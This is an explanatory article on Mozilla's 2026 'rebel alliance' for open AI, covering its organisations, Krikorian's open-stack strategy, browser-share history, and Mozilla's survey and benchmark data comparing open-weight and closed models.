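# Mozilla's "rebel alliance" against OpenAI and Anthropic

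## What Mozilla is and what it announced in January 2026

Mozilla is a group of non-profits and companies controlled by a US charity, the Mozilla Foundation. It grew out of an open source software project that began in 1998, and it is best known for the Firefox web browser. On 27 January 2026, Mozilla announced in its annual report, the State of Mozilla 2025/26, that it was gathering "a rebel alliance of sorts" to make artificial intelligence (AI) more open and reduce a few large companies' control over it. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, calls those companies "Big AI". Two days later, Jungco (2026), in *Mozilla Invests $1.4B to Build an AI ‘Rebel Alliance’*, identified them as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

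### The announcement

Mozilla argued in *Investing in a rebel alliance*, its report's chapter on money, that a handful of companies now dominate the whole AI stack (the computing hardware, trained models, data and connecting software that an AI product needs), and that this narrows who gets to build the technology and who decides what it becomes. It promised to support smaller players with its brand, its people and its reserves of about $1.4 billion, though that sum is not the alliance's budget. Surman did not claim that Mozilla could outspend anyone, and told the broadcaster CNBC, in remarks that Jungco relayed, that the alternative to the big companies consists of "a lot of small pieces".

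Mozilla's closing chapter, *Where we're going, together*, made specific promises for 2026. The group would expand the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing training data, and support new groups of projects on AI and democracy. Firefox would get an optional "AI Window" and controls that let users switch off all current and future AI features. Mozilla.ai, the group's company for developer tools, would extend its free software and launch a hosted platform for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The plans also included a version of Firefox for businesses and a paid email service, but not a large AI model of Mozilla's own.

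Mozilla describes the alliance's members differently in different chapters. The chapter on money lists open source developers, "responsible" start-ups, public-interest technologists (people who build technology for needs that markets neglect) and "anyone building AI that gives users agency, choice, and trust". *Doing for AI what we did for the web* adds fellows and philanthropists, and *Which future will you choose?* adds activists, researchers and investors. *Building collective power* presents thirteen "rebels", of whom six worked for Mozilla organisations, two were Mozilla volunteers, and five had founded start-ups in which Mozilla's venture fund had invested. All thirteen therefore already had ties to Mozilla, which makes them a narrow sample of a movement that is supposed to be much larger than Mozilla.

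The alliance has no formal membership, no contract between participants and no common budget. Mozilla (2025), the strategy paper behind the announcement, mentions "side letters", short agreements that Mozilla's venture fund uses to align itself with the founders it backs. These tie single companies to Mozilla and not to each other. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, presented this loose structure as a choice. Krikorian wrote in Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* that Mozilla is one piece of a larger movement and has "no interest in trying to own or control it". That may well be the right attitude for a movement, but it makes the alliance almost impossible to assess as a whole, since no one can say which successes belong to it. It is easier to identify what Mozilla itself has built, paid for or joined.

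Mozilla earlier used the phrase "rebel alliance" for the volunteers and outside organisations that had supported its products since Firefox 1.0 in 2004. Surman applied it to AI in November 2025, two months before the report. By the summer of 2026, the proposed alliance extended to governments. In *Mozilla President*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Surman (2026) called for a "middle-power, open-source coalition" led by Canada and the European Union. As evidence that such states need one, Surman cited the US government's decision to suspend access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, which had alarmed governments and companies abroad. A coalition of states differs from a network of start-ups and volunteers because states, unlike Mozilla, can change what government offices buy.

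In an early reaction, PC Gamer called the report "kind of bonkers" but liked its direction. It also recognized a familiar argument in the report, that AI is coming regardless and so it is better for ethical people to build it. PC Gamer said tech companies had reasoned this way before and then changed direction, and gave OpenAI as an example. The comparison has some force, because OpenAI also began as a non-profit. Having a charity at the top did not stop it from becoming one of the companies Mozilla now opposes, which makes it more important who owns Mozilla.

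### Who owns whom

When the report came out, the Foundation, which dates from 2003, owned and controlled all the companies in the group. In June 2026 Mozilla placed a second charity, Mozilla.org, between the Foundation and the companies. In Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we*, Surman explained that the group had become a browser maker, an email company, an AI start-up, a data platform, an investor and a foundation, and needed one body to divide the money and set a long-term strategy. According to Mozilla's wiki, Mozilla.org now owns the operating subsidiaries and the trademarks and pays the Foundation a yearly grant. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board and includes Mozilla.org in its accounts. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on the change, confirms the date and the new body's role.

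The Foundation keeps final authority through its power over the board, but decisions about strategy and money are made one level below it. Every part of the group is still either a non-profit or owned by one.

Six organisations do the work. The heads are those that Mozilla lists on its leadership page and its wiki.

| Organisation | What it does | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | Gives grants and fellowships, runs community programmes | Nabiha Syed |
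| Mozilla Corporation | Makes Firefox | Anthony Enzor-DeMeo |
| MZLA Technologies | Makes the email program Thunderbird and, since 2026, Thunderbolt, an AI client for organisations | Ryan Sipes |
| Mozilla Ventures | Buys stakes in young technology companies | Mohamed Nanabhay |
| Mozilla.ai | Makes open source tools for AI developers | John Dickerson |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Runs a platform on which people and institutions share data on their own terms | EM Lewis-Jong |

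These organisations are very unequal. Mozilla's *What we're building* still named Firefox as the group's biggest priority, and Firefox is also what gives the group any reach among ordinary users. The size of that reach is uncertain. The January report put Firefox at about 200 million monthly users, whereas the strategy paper of June 2025 had put it at 145 million. Mozilla did not reconcile the two figures, and growth on that scale in half a year would be surprising for a browser that the strategy paper describes as "widely viewed as outdated".

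Mozilla now gives Surman's title as President of Mozilla.org. Some press reports wrongly called him president of Mozilla Corporation. Enzor-DeMeo is the Corporation's chief executive, and Surman only sits on its board. Jungco wrote "Mozilla Foundation President", which is closer, since the Mozilla.org team still worked inside the Foundation in January. Before becoming president, Surman ran the Foundation for 15 years as its executive director.

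### From 2021 to the end of 2026

The January announcement came late in a longer change of direction, which the strategy paper divides into three phases: expansion in 2022 and 2023, when Mozilla started new organisations; strength in 2024 and 2025, when it hired new leaders; and impact from 2026, when it would "ship truly new things".

- **Mid-2021:** Mozilla's leaders begin to work out a new strategy, with first proposals for a venture fund and an AI company.
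- **Late 2022 and early 2023:** Mozilla launches Mozilla Ventures and then Mozilla.ai.
- **June 2025:** Mozilla completes its strategy paper for 2026 to 2028.
- **November 2025:** Surman makes the paper public in a post on the blog of Mozilla, under the motto of doing for AI what Mozilla did for the web. The Data Collective first opens in the same month, as Gillin (2026), in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*, reported.
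- **8 January 2026:** Krikorian sets out the plan for open source AI in *Owners, not renters*.
- **27 January 2026:** Mozilla publishes the State of Mozilla report with its call for a rebel alliance.
- **June 2026:** Mozilla.org takes over the companies and trademarks. On 29 June Surman's appeal to the middle powers appears.
- **20 August 2026:** Surman presents a framework for openness in AI, in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*.
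- **16 September 2026:** Mozilla announces a partnership with Mistral, a French AI company.

Mozilla's plan called for results in 2026. The weaknesses listed in its strategy paper included a small pool of people with AI experience, a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results, and "Slow". The paper also acknowledged that Mozilla had "yet to become a player in its own right in open source AI".

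### Closed, open-weight and open source models

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its makers set by training it on data. How open the model is depends on how much of this its makers release.

A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, stays on its owner's computers. Outsiders can use it only through the owner's apps or through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The owner can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it, and customers can do little except leave.

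An open-weight model is one whose developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The developers may still keep the training data and code secret, in which case users can adapt the model but cannot see how it was made.

Open source AI, in the fuller sense, also lets people use, study, change and share a model's components. For example, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle releases OLMo with its weights, its training data and the code used to produce it. People disagree about how many components a developer must publish to call a model open source, and Mozilla often uses "open source AI" for models that are only open-weight.

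The weights matter most for the question of dependence, because no company can take back a copy that someone else already holds. But companies can stop releasing new versions, and Mozilla does not make the leading open models itself. Its strategy paper lists this among the threats. If the large US companies and the Chinese ones stop releasing open models, and no public project fills the gap, Mozilla's strategy is "obsolete / outflanked".

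### The companies on the other side

Jungco noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised tens of billions of dollars by the time of the announcement, and as of December 2026 they offer the strongest publicly available models. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score yet on an index that combines many tests of ability. Six days later, it found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users, six times the higher of Mozilla's two figures for monthly Firefox users.

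The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models in ability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest of them at the start of December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* But the best open-weight models are Chinese, which is awkward for Mozilla because Surman wants AI that reflects voices "outside Silicon Valley and China's AI labs". A company that moves from Claude to Kimi is no longer bound by Anthropic's terms and can keep its copy of the model for good, but it still depends on a Chinese lab for the next model.

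### A test for each case

Mozilla has set itself targets under a "double bottom line", its term for judging its organisations and investments on both mission and money. By 2028, every operating organisation in the group should have at least one flagship AI product that advances the Mozilla Manifesto, the group's statement of principles; 40 percent did at the time of the strategy paper. Income from sources other than search should grow by 20 percent a year, from about $90 million in 2025. At least three organisations should each earn more than $25 million a year from outside sources, up from one.

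These goals are sensible for a non-profit that depends on search income, but they measure Mozilla's own health. Mozilla could meet all of them without OpenAI or Anthropic losing any customers. Its wider aims, such as easy access to open AI for everyone, have no numerical targets.

Judging the alliance therefore requires knowing more about each project: what Mozilla promised, how much money it committed rather than merely holds, what it had delivered by December 2026, and how the result could make anyone less dependent on the leading AI companies.

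The last question is the hardest, and a project can do well on the other three and still fail it. In 2025, for example, Mozilla put links to several AI companies' services in the Firefox sidebar. People may find the links useful, but a user who opens a closed chatbot from the sidebar depends on its owner just as much as before. A tool that lets a programmer replace one company's model with another's in a few minutes is more promising, because a customer who can leave easily has some power over price and terms. Even so, the tool reduces dependence only if programmers use it to switch, or at least get better terms because they could.

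## The "Owners, not renters" strategy

Making it easy to switch models is a major part of the plan Krikorian set out in Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* on 8 January 2026. The title compares using a closed model to renting a home, where the landlord can change the terms at any time. Krikorian wants people and companies to own their AI instead, meaning that they can run it themselves.

The US government's suspension of access to Mythos in June gave some support to the comparison with renting, although the model's provider did not make the decision. *AI Shouldn't Require a Permission Slip*, a short note on Krikorian's website, describes an off switch that none of the customers controlled. A company with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model could have kept working.

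### The argument in steps

Without the rhetoric, Krikorian's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is becoming the intermediary between people and the internet, so control over AI brings control over what people find and do online.
2. Closed AI systems are ahead because they are easier to use.
3. The obstacle for open AI is therefore developer experience, the time and trouble it takes a programmer to get something working. Developers have nothing against openness in principle.
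4. Good engineering can solve problems of that kind.
5. Openness wins when it is the better deal, so open AI can win once someone makes it as easy to use as closed AI.

Krikorian calls the new intermediary "Layer 8", presumably because engineers traditionally divide a network into seven layers and AI agents would sit on top of them. Engineers call a browser a "user agent" because it acts for its user, for example by blocking ads. An AI agent will do far more for its user, including filtering information and negotiating, and Krikorian asks whose side it will be on.

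Krikorian acknowledges the appeal of closed systems and admits to using them for late-night projects. A developer who sends a single request to one of the big companies' APIs can have a working prototype in minutes, because the chips, model, hosting, safety filters and billing all come in one package. With open systems, the models are in one place, but the software for testing them, filtering their output and giving them a memory comes from dozens of separate projects that rarely work together.

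That explains a lot, but probably not everything. Krikorian wrote that the gap in capability was "closing fast" and that the remaining gap was in usability. In December 2026 the strongest models are still closed, and developers who need them for a task won't switch just because open models have better tools. Krikorian also concludes that open models must offer a better deal, one that is "cheaper, more capable, and just as easy to use". If he means all three, open models will lose for as long as the leading labs stay ahead. For most purposes, though, an open model only needs to be good enough for the job and cost less.

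Krikorian gives four reasons to think the moment is favourable. Small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights), have become good at specific tasks and run on hardware that organisations already own. Companies are finding it cheaper to host their own models, governments no longer want to rely on foreign platforms for important technology, and consumers expect AI to work across their tools without tying them to one supplier. On cost, Krikorian cites Pinterest, which says it saved millions of dollars by moving to open source AI infrastructure. But Pinterest is a poor guide to what others would save, because it has hundreds of millions of users and can keep its hardware busy, while a small firm pays for its hardware even when it is idle.

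### The closed loop and the open stack

Krikorian says the dominant companies own every layer of their products, with closed applications running on closed models that learn from closed data on closed computing hardware. Each company uses its data to improve its model, which improves the application, which then generates more data that only the company can use. Krikorian calls this a flywheel and expects it to end in something like AOL, the closed online service of the 1990s, "except far more centralized".

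If the loop is strong, a competitor with equally good software would still be at a disadvantage because it would lack the data. So far the loop does not seem to have been decisive. The best open-weight models have stayed close behind the leaders, even though their makers cannot see what people type into ChatGPT. The loop could matter more as agents take on work inside companies, because there is little public text about that work to learn from.

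Krikorian proposes an open stack of four layers as an alternative to the closed one. Each layer corresponds to an area where he thinks a push could still change habits.

| Layer | Why there is an opening | What the open version would offer | Mozilla's commitment for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | Developers dislike lock-in, but the fastest route still runs through closed APIs | Software for building with AI that works with any supplier's model | any-suite, a set of tools from Mozilla.ai |
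| Data | People no longer accept that companies may scrape the web without asking | Records of where data came from, consent, and the right to move it | A marketplace run by the Mozilla Data Collective |
| Models | Small, specialised and multilingual models are improving | Interchangeable models that users can inspect and adjust | Venture stakes and grants for others |
| Computing hardware | Access to special chips decides who can train and run large models | Hardware spread over many owners and places | Nothing specific |

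Mozilla made two more commitments, for a total of five. It promised to work with governments and companies that adopt AI they can control and audit, so that it could learn where the open stack breaks. It also promised to serve open source developers with a newsletter, meetups, surveys and a developer track at its festival, MozFest.

The empty cell in the table is a serious gap, since Krikorian himself calls computing hardware "the choke point". Mozilla was more concrete in its strategy paper of June 2025. It proposed to explore federated training with a start-up called Flower. In federated training, many machines each learn from their own data and share only the results. Mozilla also wanted to look for start-ups, and perhaps fund academics, working on designs that need less computing power. Some of the promised stakes and grants may go to such work, but Krikorian did not commit Mozilla to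 it.

### Firefox against Internet Explorer

Krikorian cites Mozilla's own history as proof that an open newcomer can beat an entrenched product. He writes that Microsoft's Internet Explorer controlled 95 percent of the browser market twenty-five years ago, and that Firefox brought that down to 55 percent "in just a few years". Surman had used the same figures in the November 2025 Mozilla blog post that introduced the strategy.

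The figures are roughly right, though the date is too early. Measuring firms estimate browser share from visits to their clients' websites, and their results differ widely. For November 2008, Net Applications put Internet Explorer at 69.78 percent (Fortune, 2008), while OneStat put it at 81.36 percent. In early 2001, twenty-five years before Krikorian's post, two of these firms put its share at about 87 percent. Its share reached 95 percent in 2002 and was still there in June 2004, five months before Mozilla released Firefox 1.0.

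Internet Explorer's share fell to 55 percent about five years after that release. W3Counter put it just below that level in July 2009, and StatCounter put it just above in January 2010. StatOwl, which counted mostly American visitors, still had it at 66 percent. Firefox deserves most of the credit, because by StatCounter's measure it then held nearly 32 percent. Chrome, which Google had launched in 2008, held only 6 percent.

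Krikorian's account of market shares stops there, at about the height of Firefox's success. StatCounter's figures for desktop computers show how it went on:

| Month | Internet Explorer (%) | Firefox (%) | Chrome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 65.4 | 27.0 | 1.4 |
| January 2010 | 55.3 | 31.6 | 6.0 |
| July 2012 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 33.8 |
| January 2016 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 57.8 |
| January 2019 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 70.9 |
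| September 2026 | not listed | 6.0 | 65.7 |

Chrome passed Firefox in November 2011, by 25.69 percent to 25.23, according to The Sociable's *Chrome on track to become world’s dominant browser, overtakes Firefox globally*. Firefox has lost share for most of the period since. Neowin's *Google Chrome continues crushing other browsers, reaches new all-time high* (2025) put it below 5 percent of desktop use in October 2025, so the 6 percent of September 2026 looks like a small recovery, though it may be noise. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives Firefox about 3.7 percent across all devices, almost unchanged from a year earlier, and a falling share on desktops. StatCounter gives it less than 1 percent on phones.

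The early years support Krikorian's rule about the better deal. Surman says people noticed that Firefox was faster and blocked pop-up ads, and probably few cared about its licence. But Microsoft made it easier for Mozilla to compete by taking five years to follow Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, with version 7 in 2006. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November 2026, and an open competitor cannot count on either of them going five years without a major release.

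### LAMP and the cost of running a model

Krikorian's other precedent is LAMP, a set of free programs that many early websites ran on: the operating system Linux, the web server Apache, the database MySQL and the programming language PHP. Each did one job, and a developer could replace it with something else. Krikorian thinks LAMP won because it became easier to use than commercial products and let people build things that no commercial platform would have prioritised. At a Linux conference in California in March 2026, he was due to present Mozilla's investments and grants as steps towards a "LAMP stack for AI" that is as simple as a single API call.

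The economics of AI differ from those of earlier open-source software, though. Once someone has written Apache, another copy costs next to nothing and runs on a cheap computer. According to research Surman cites, firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. That saving comes from code that a few people write and millions copy. Anyone can copy a model's weights just as cheaply, but every answer the model gives requires a great deal of calculation on expensive chips, and only a few companies can train a leading model. AI brings "significant marginal costs per user", according to the strategy paper itself.

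The hardware needed to run a model depends on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the model to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop, at some loss of quality. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, so it needs a server with several expensive chips.

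In June 2026, Krikorian told Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, that his personal AI agent, which looks after his calendar and logs his meals, costs him about $1,500 a month. Running it on his own laptop might reduce that to about $50, which he thought "still too expensive for most users". He also conceded that he had been too hopeful about prices. The cost per token, the word fragment that models read and write, had fallen as he expected, but agents now use so many more tokens that the saving disappears.

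The best reply is that customers can own a model without owning the hardware. Any hosting company can run the same open-weight model if its licence allows, so a customer whose host raises prices can move to another and keep the same model. With Claude, only Anthropic can decide who sells access. Customers still have to cover the cost of the chips, but competition limits how much hosts can charge above it. Strictly speaking, the customer is still renting, but being able to switch hosts would already weaken the hold of the companies Mozilla opposes.

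Krikorian has also narrowed the claim. The strategy paper called for an open ecosystem that "matches the capabilities of Big AI" and eventually wins against it. He told Hendrix that he wants OpenAI and Anthropic to exist at the "extreme frontier", where the work takes a lot of capital, and open systems to handle commodity use. In the note on his website, he writes that "the other ninety percent of the work" isn't worth renting, but he gives no source for the number. Mozilla's own practice fits this division. Anthropic gave the Firefox team access to Mythos, which found a series of security flaws that people had missed for decades, and Krikorian said he was very grateful for it.

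This version of the strategy is much easier to defend, but it leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with the most demanding work, which may well be the most profitable.

### Open code and concentrated power

Open code does not always spread power, as Chrome shows. Google publishes most of Chrome's code as an open source project called Chromium, and Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on that code in 2020, but Google still took about two thirds of the browser market. It could advertise Chrome on the world's most popular search page and preinstall it on Android phones, and an open source licence does not offset these advantages.

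A defender of Mozilla can answer that a large market share doesn't necessarily lock users in. When Internet Explorer was at its peak, many websites worked properly only in that browser, so leaving it meant losing part of the web. Today a Chrome user can install Firefox in a minute and nearly every site will work, and a company that dislikes Google's decisions can change Chromium's code and release its own browser. On this view, Mozilla won people the freedom to leave, and they still have it even if few use it. Krikorian ends his post with a similar argument, that open alternatives have to exist because "that keeps everyone honest". For AI, this modest aim would mean that OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their customers but have to treat them better.

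LAMP presents a harder problem, which the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly noticed more than twenty years ago. *The Open Source Paradigm Shift* (2004) describes how he used to ask audiences of computer professionals who used Linux, and 20 to 80 percent raised their hands. When he asked who used Google, which ran on 100,000 Linux servers, everyone raised their hands. Google had built a closed service from open software. eWeek's *OReilly Gazes Into the Future of Open Source* reports that he concluded such companies tie users in through data and no longer through proprietary software, and quotes his warning that in such a world "open and free software does not guarantee freedom".

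Krikorian's claim that open systems also beat closed ones in personal computers has the same flaw. *OSBC2004* (2004), a set of notes on one of O'Reilly's talks, says that power passed from hardware to software, and the result was Microsoft, which Firefox later had to fight. In both cases, openness made one layer cheap and interchangeable, and a new company came to dominate the layer above.

If AI follows this pattern, cheap open models would hurt companies that depend on selling access to their models, as Mozilla hopes. Power might then shift to whoever owns the agent that people talk to every day. OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, is better placed to hold that position than anyone in the alliance.

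Although LAMP did not prevent the rise of giants such as Facebook, it also made independent projects such as Wikipedia affordable. Krikorian's stack also includes a data layer with consent and portability built in, which is close to what O'Reilly recommended when he urged open source developers to set standards for users' control of their data. Portability would help a good deal if people could take their history from ChatGPT to a competitor, but Mozilla cannot do this alone. OpenAI would have to adopt the standard, or a government would have to impose it.

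### What the June 2025 paper adds

The owner of the daily agent matters so much that one would expect Firefox among the five commitments. It is not there. Krikorian's post covers only part of the strategy in Mozilla's paper of June 2025, which has three pillars:

- **Developer platforms:** open source AI that lets developers build on their own terms, with Mozilla.ai as a focal point.
- **Consumer products:** trustworthy AI products, starting from Firefox and Thunderbird, with business models that fit Mozilla's values.
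- **Public interest AI:** technology that markets neglect, which Mozilla would build with communities, philanthropists and governments outside the big technology centres.

Krikorian mainly discusses the developer platforms, along with data and government work from the public interest pillar. He says little about consumer products, although he opens by asking whose side people's new "user agent" will be on. In the paper, the three pillars support one another. Open tools supply the parts for consumer and public products, which in turn strengthen the tools. Mozilla also calls this a flywheel. Google and OpenAI each have more than a billion users to drive theirs, while Mozilla has to start with a browser that few people use on their phones.

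The paper identified the "middle layer", the software that connects models with data and applications, as Mozilla's best chance. It compared this layer to the Linux distributions of the 1990s, which bundled Linux with the other programs people needed so that users no longer had to assemble a system themselves. As evidence that the layer matters, Krikorian told Hendrix that a harness, the software that breaks a task into steps and gives them to the model one at a time, improves results on coding tasks by about 10 to 20 percent with the same model. He said smaller companies can afford to build one. He named no study for the figure. Even if it is right, a good harness improves closed models too, so it reduces dependence on them only if it also makes them easy to replace.

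The weaknesses that Mozilla admits in the paper could hinder this plan. Making open AI as easy as a single API call requires engineering and speed, but Mozilla lists few people with AI experience and slow execution among its weaknesses. Under threats, it adds that others are moving faster while Mozilla is "still getting started". The third weakness is its dependence on search, which supplied about 85 percent of revenue. Mozilla expected search to collapse as people turn to generative AI, so the success of OpenAI and Anthropic could shrink the income it needs to oppose them.

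Mozilla's answer to its lack of talent is that it need not write most of the code itself. It went back to an early mission statement that described the project as a "switchboard" for thousands of contributors across the internet. This approach is sensible for a small organisation, and it worked for Firefox. In AI, however, it leaves Mozilla dependent on the companies that train open models, and those companies may stop releasing them.

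By the summer of 2026 that risk had a political side. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, had come close to the leading closed models, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) described how the White House turned to its strongest trade and sanctions tools. The US government objected to smuggled chips and fraudulent use of APIs, not to open weights as such. Sanctions could still make it harder for Western companies to use Chinese models, or for Chinese labs to train new ones. Copies already downloaded would continue to run, but they would fall further behind the closed models with every new release.

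## What Mozilla's 2026 survey and report show about open models

Krikorian's plan assumes that open models are already good enough for most work, and that people avoid them mainly because they are hard to deploy. His evidence is in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which Mozilla published on 14 July and revised on 15 September. It combines a survey of developers with traffic data and other organisations' tests. The report usually uses "open" to mean open-weight, and none of the sixteen releases Mozilla checked came with its data recipe.

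Mozilla has an interest in what the report concludes. Krikorian described it to TIME as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The conclusion that open models lack tools rather than ability especially suits Mozilla, because Mozilla.ai makes such tools. Still, Mozilla also published many numbers that weaken its case.

### Who uses open models

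The research firm SlashData ran the survey with Mozilla in May 2026. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a sample of 1,494 developers worldwide, all adding AI features to their applications. The results therefore don't cover people who chat with ChatGPT or companies that buy finished AI products. SlashData's comparison of companies by size uses a subset of 954 professional developers, and Mozilla's table of obstacles covers 1,411 respondents, probably everyone who was using open models or had given them up.

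Across the whole sample, 79 percent of respondents used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Half used both, 29 percent used only open models and 21 percent used only closed ones. These figures measure how many people used each type of model, not how much they used it. A developer who sorts support emails with a small open model and uses Claude for everything else counts as a user of both.

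The half who use both open and closed models may be the most interesting group to Mozilla. They still pay OpenAI, Anthropic or another closed supplier, but they have some experience with an alternative, which should make it easier to leave. The 29 percent with no closed supplier may include some who never had one.

Adoption of open models was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89 percent in each. Mozilla found closed models ahead only in South America and Western Europe. The Western European result is a little awkward for Surman, who wants the European Union to help lead a coalition for open source AI.

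### The production gap

Among developers who used open models, 51 percent ran them in production, meaning in a live product or service, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Mozilla emphasises this 12-point gap. At the pilot stage, when companies run small-scale trials, the gap was only 5 points.

However, the two percentages are shares of different groups. If 79 percent of the sample used open models and 51 percent of those had them in production, about 40 percent of all the developers ran an open model in production. The same calculation for closed models gives about 45 percent. Part of the 12-point gap may arise because more people try open models, which are easy to download and abandon.

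In *Open it up*, an August interview in Artifacts, Krikorian said that 70 percent of developers had tried open source AI but only about 30 percent of those had reached production, or "20-something percent overall". He was apparently quoting from memory, and the survey's result is nearly twice as high.

SlashData also found that the production rate for open models, among professional developers who use them, ranged from 53 to 57 percent across company sizes. For closed models, the rate rose from 54 percent in businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73 percent in those with more than 1,000. There was therefore hardly any gap between open and closed models in small businesses, and most of the difference comes from larger companies.

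SlashData reasons that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models, as they do with closed ones. It concludes that the obstacle is a lack of software and services around the model. That is plausible, but better tools would solve only part of the problem, because large companies also buy differently. They want support contracts and proof that a supplier meets security and privacy rules, which Mozilla notes closed suppliers include by default. They can also afford closed models more easily, so they have less reason to persist when an open one causes trouble.

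Respondents named these obstacles most often:

| Obstacle | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Four other complaints, such as poor documentation and difficulty comparing models, got 17 or 18 percent each. Poor performance ranked near the bottom, and Mozilla concludes that "the gap is tooling, not capability".

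The table alone does not establish that. The most common complaint is about the cost of computing, which good software can reduce but not remove. The shares for the different complaints are also close together, and one respondent in six found the models too weak. Developers may never have tried open models on tasks where they expected them to fail, and so would not have complained about the results.

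Mozilla's comparison of people who kept using open models with those who stopped provides better evidence. Both groups complained about cost and compliance at about the same rate, but those who stopped complained more about operating the models. So the difficulty of running open models does seem to drive people away, at least among those who had chosen to try one. Mozilla.ai's tools and the project backed by Canada are both meant to reduce that difficulty.

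### What the headline numbers compare

Mozilla relies on three main measures of ability. The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines a model's results on a set of tests into one score, and the firm sometimes changes the tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, on which Claude Fable 5.2 later set its record, uses a scale meant for comparing models over time. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

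Mozilla derived several summary figures from these and from price lists, and the figures look contradictory. In July Mozilla announced that the performance gap had narrowed to "just 3%". civictech.guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) explains that the average gap was 3.3 percent and had recently been about zero, so it was growing. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* summarises an edition with data from later in July, which gave a gap of 4 points. In September the gap was 3 points or 2, depending on the line.

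| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 3 percent (first July edition) | Open models and the top closed ones, on average |
| 4 points (late July data) | Kimi K3, at 57 on the Intelligence Index, and Claude Opus 5, at 61 |
| 3 points, at 60 percent of the price (September) | The best open model and the highest-scoring closed model on the Intelligence Index |
| 2 points, at 30 percent of the price (September) | The best open model and Claude Fable 5, which was not the highest scorer |
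| 5 points (September) | The best open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| 8 points, or about four months | The average gap on Epoch's index over time |
| 50-fold or 60-fold cheaper | The cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, now and three to four years ago |

On an index where the leaders score about 60, a gap of 3 points is about 5 percent, not 3 percent. The two price ratios are consistent if Fable 5 cost twice as much as the closed model that beat it. Both ratios use list prices per token, so the savings are smaller when an open model needs more tokens to finish a job.

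Krikorian told Artifacts that open models are "around 50 times cheaper" than closed ones, but the last row does not measure that difference. In Mozilla's own comparison, the best open model cost between a third and three fifths as much as its closed competitors. Prices of open models can also rise. On 16 August the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase in Mozilla's data.

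### What a lag of four months means

Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's results and found that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Mozilla's example is Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours. An open model that is 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of 12 / 1.74, or about 7 hours. When open models reach 12 hours, 4.4 months later, closed models will be at about 21 hours. The difference grows from about 5 hours to about 9 even though the lag stays the same.

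A company whose longest tasks take a person two hours would probably not notice the difference between the two models, but one that wants to hand over two days of programming at a time would. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks, and one with a 7-hour horizon will finish some 10-hour tasks, so Mozilla oversimplifies when it claims that under eight hours "either model does the job" and that past twelve neither does.

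Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Such forecasts deserve little trust. In *Prediction* in June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not really believe this, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months for the whole period.

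### The gap in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the lag was still 93 days on the same date. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. He took an open-weight model's score and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights on 4 November. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, the shortest lag at release of the five that Raschka lists. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

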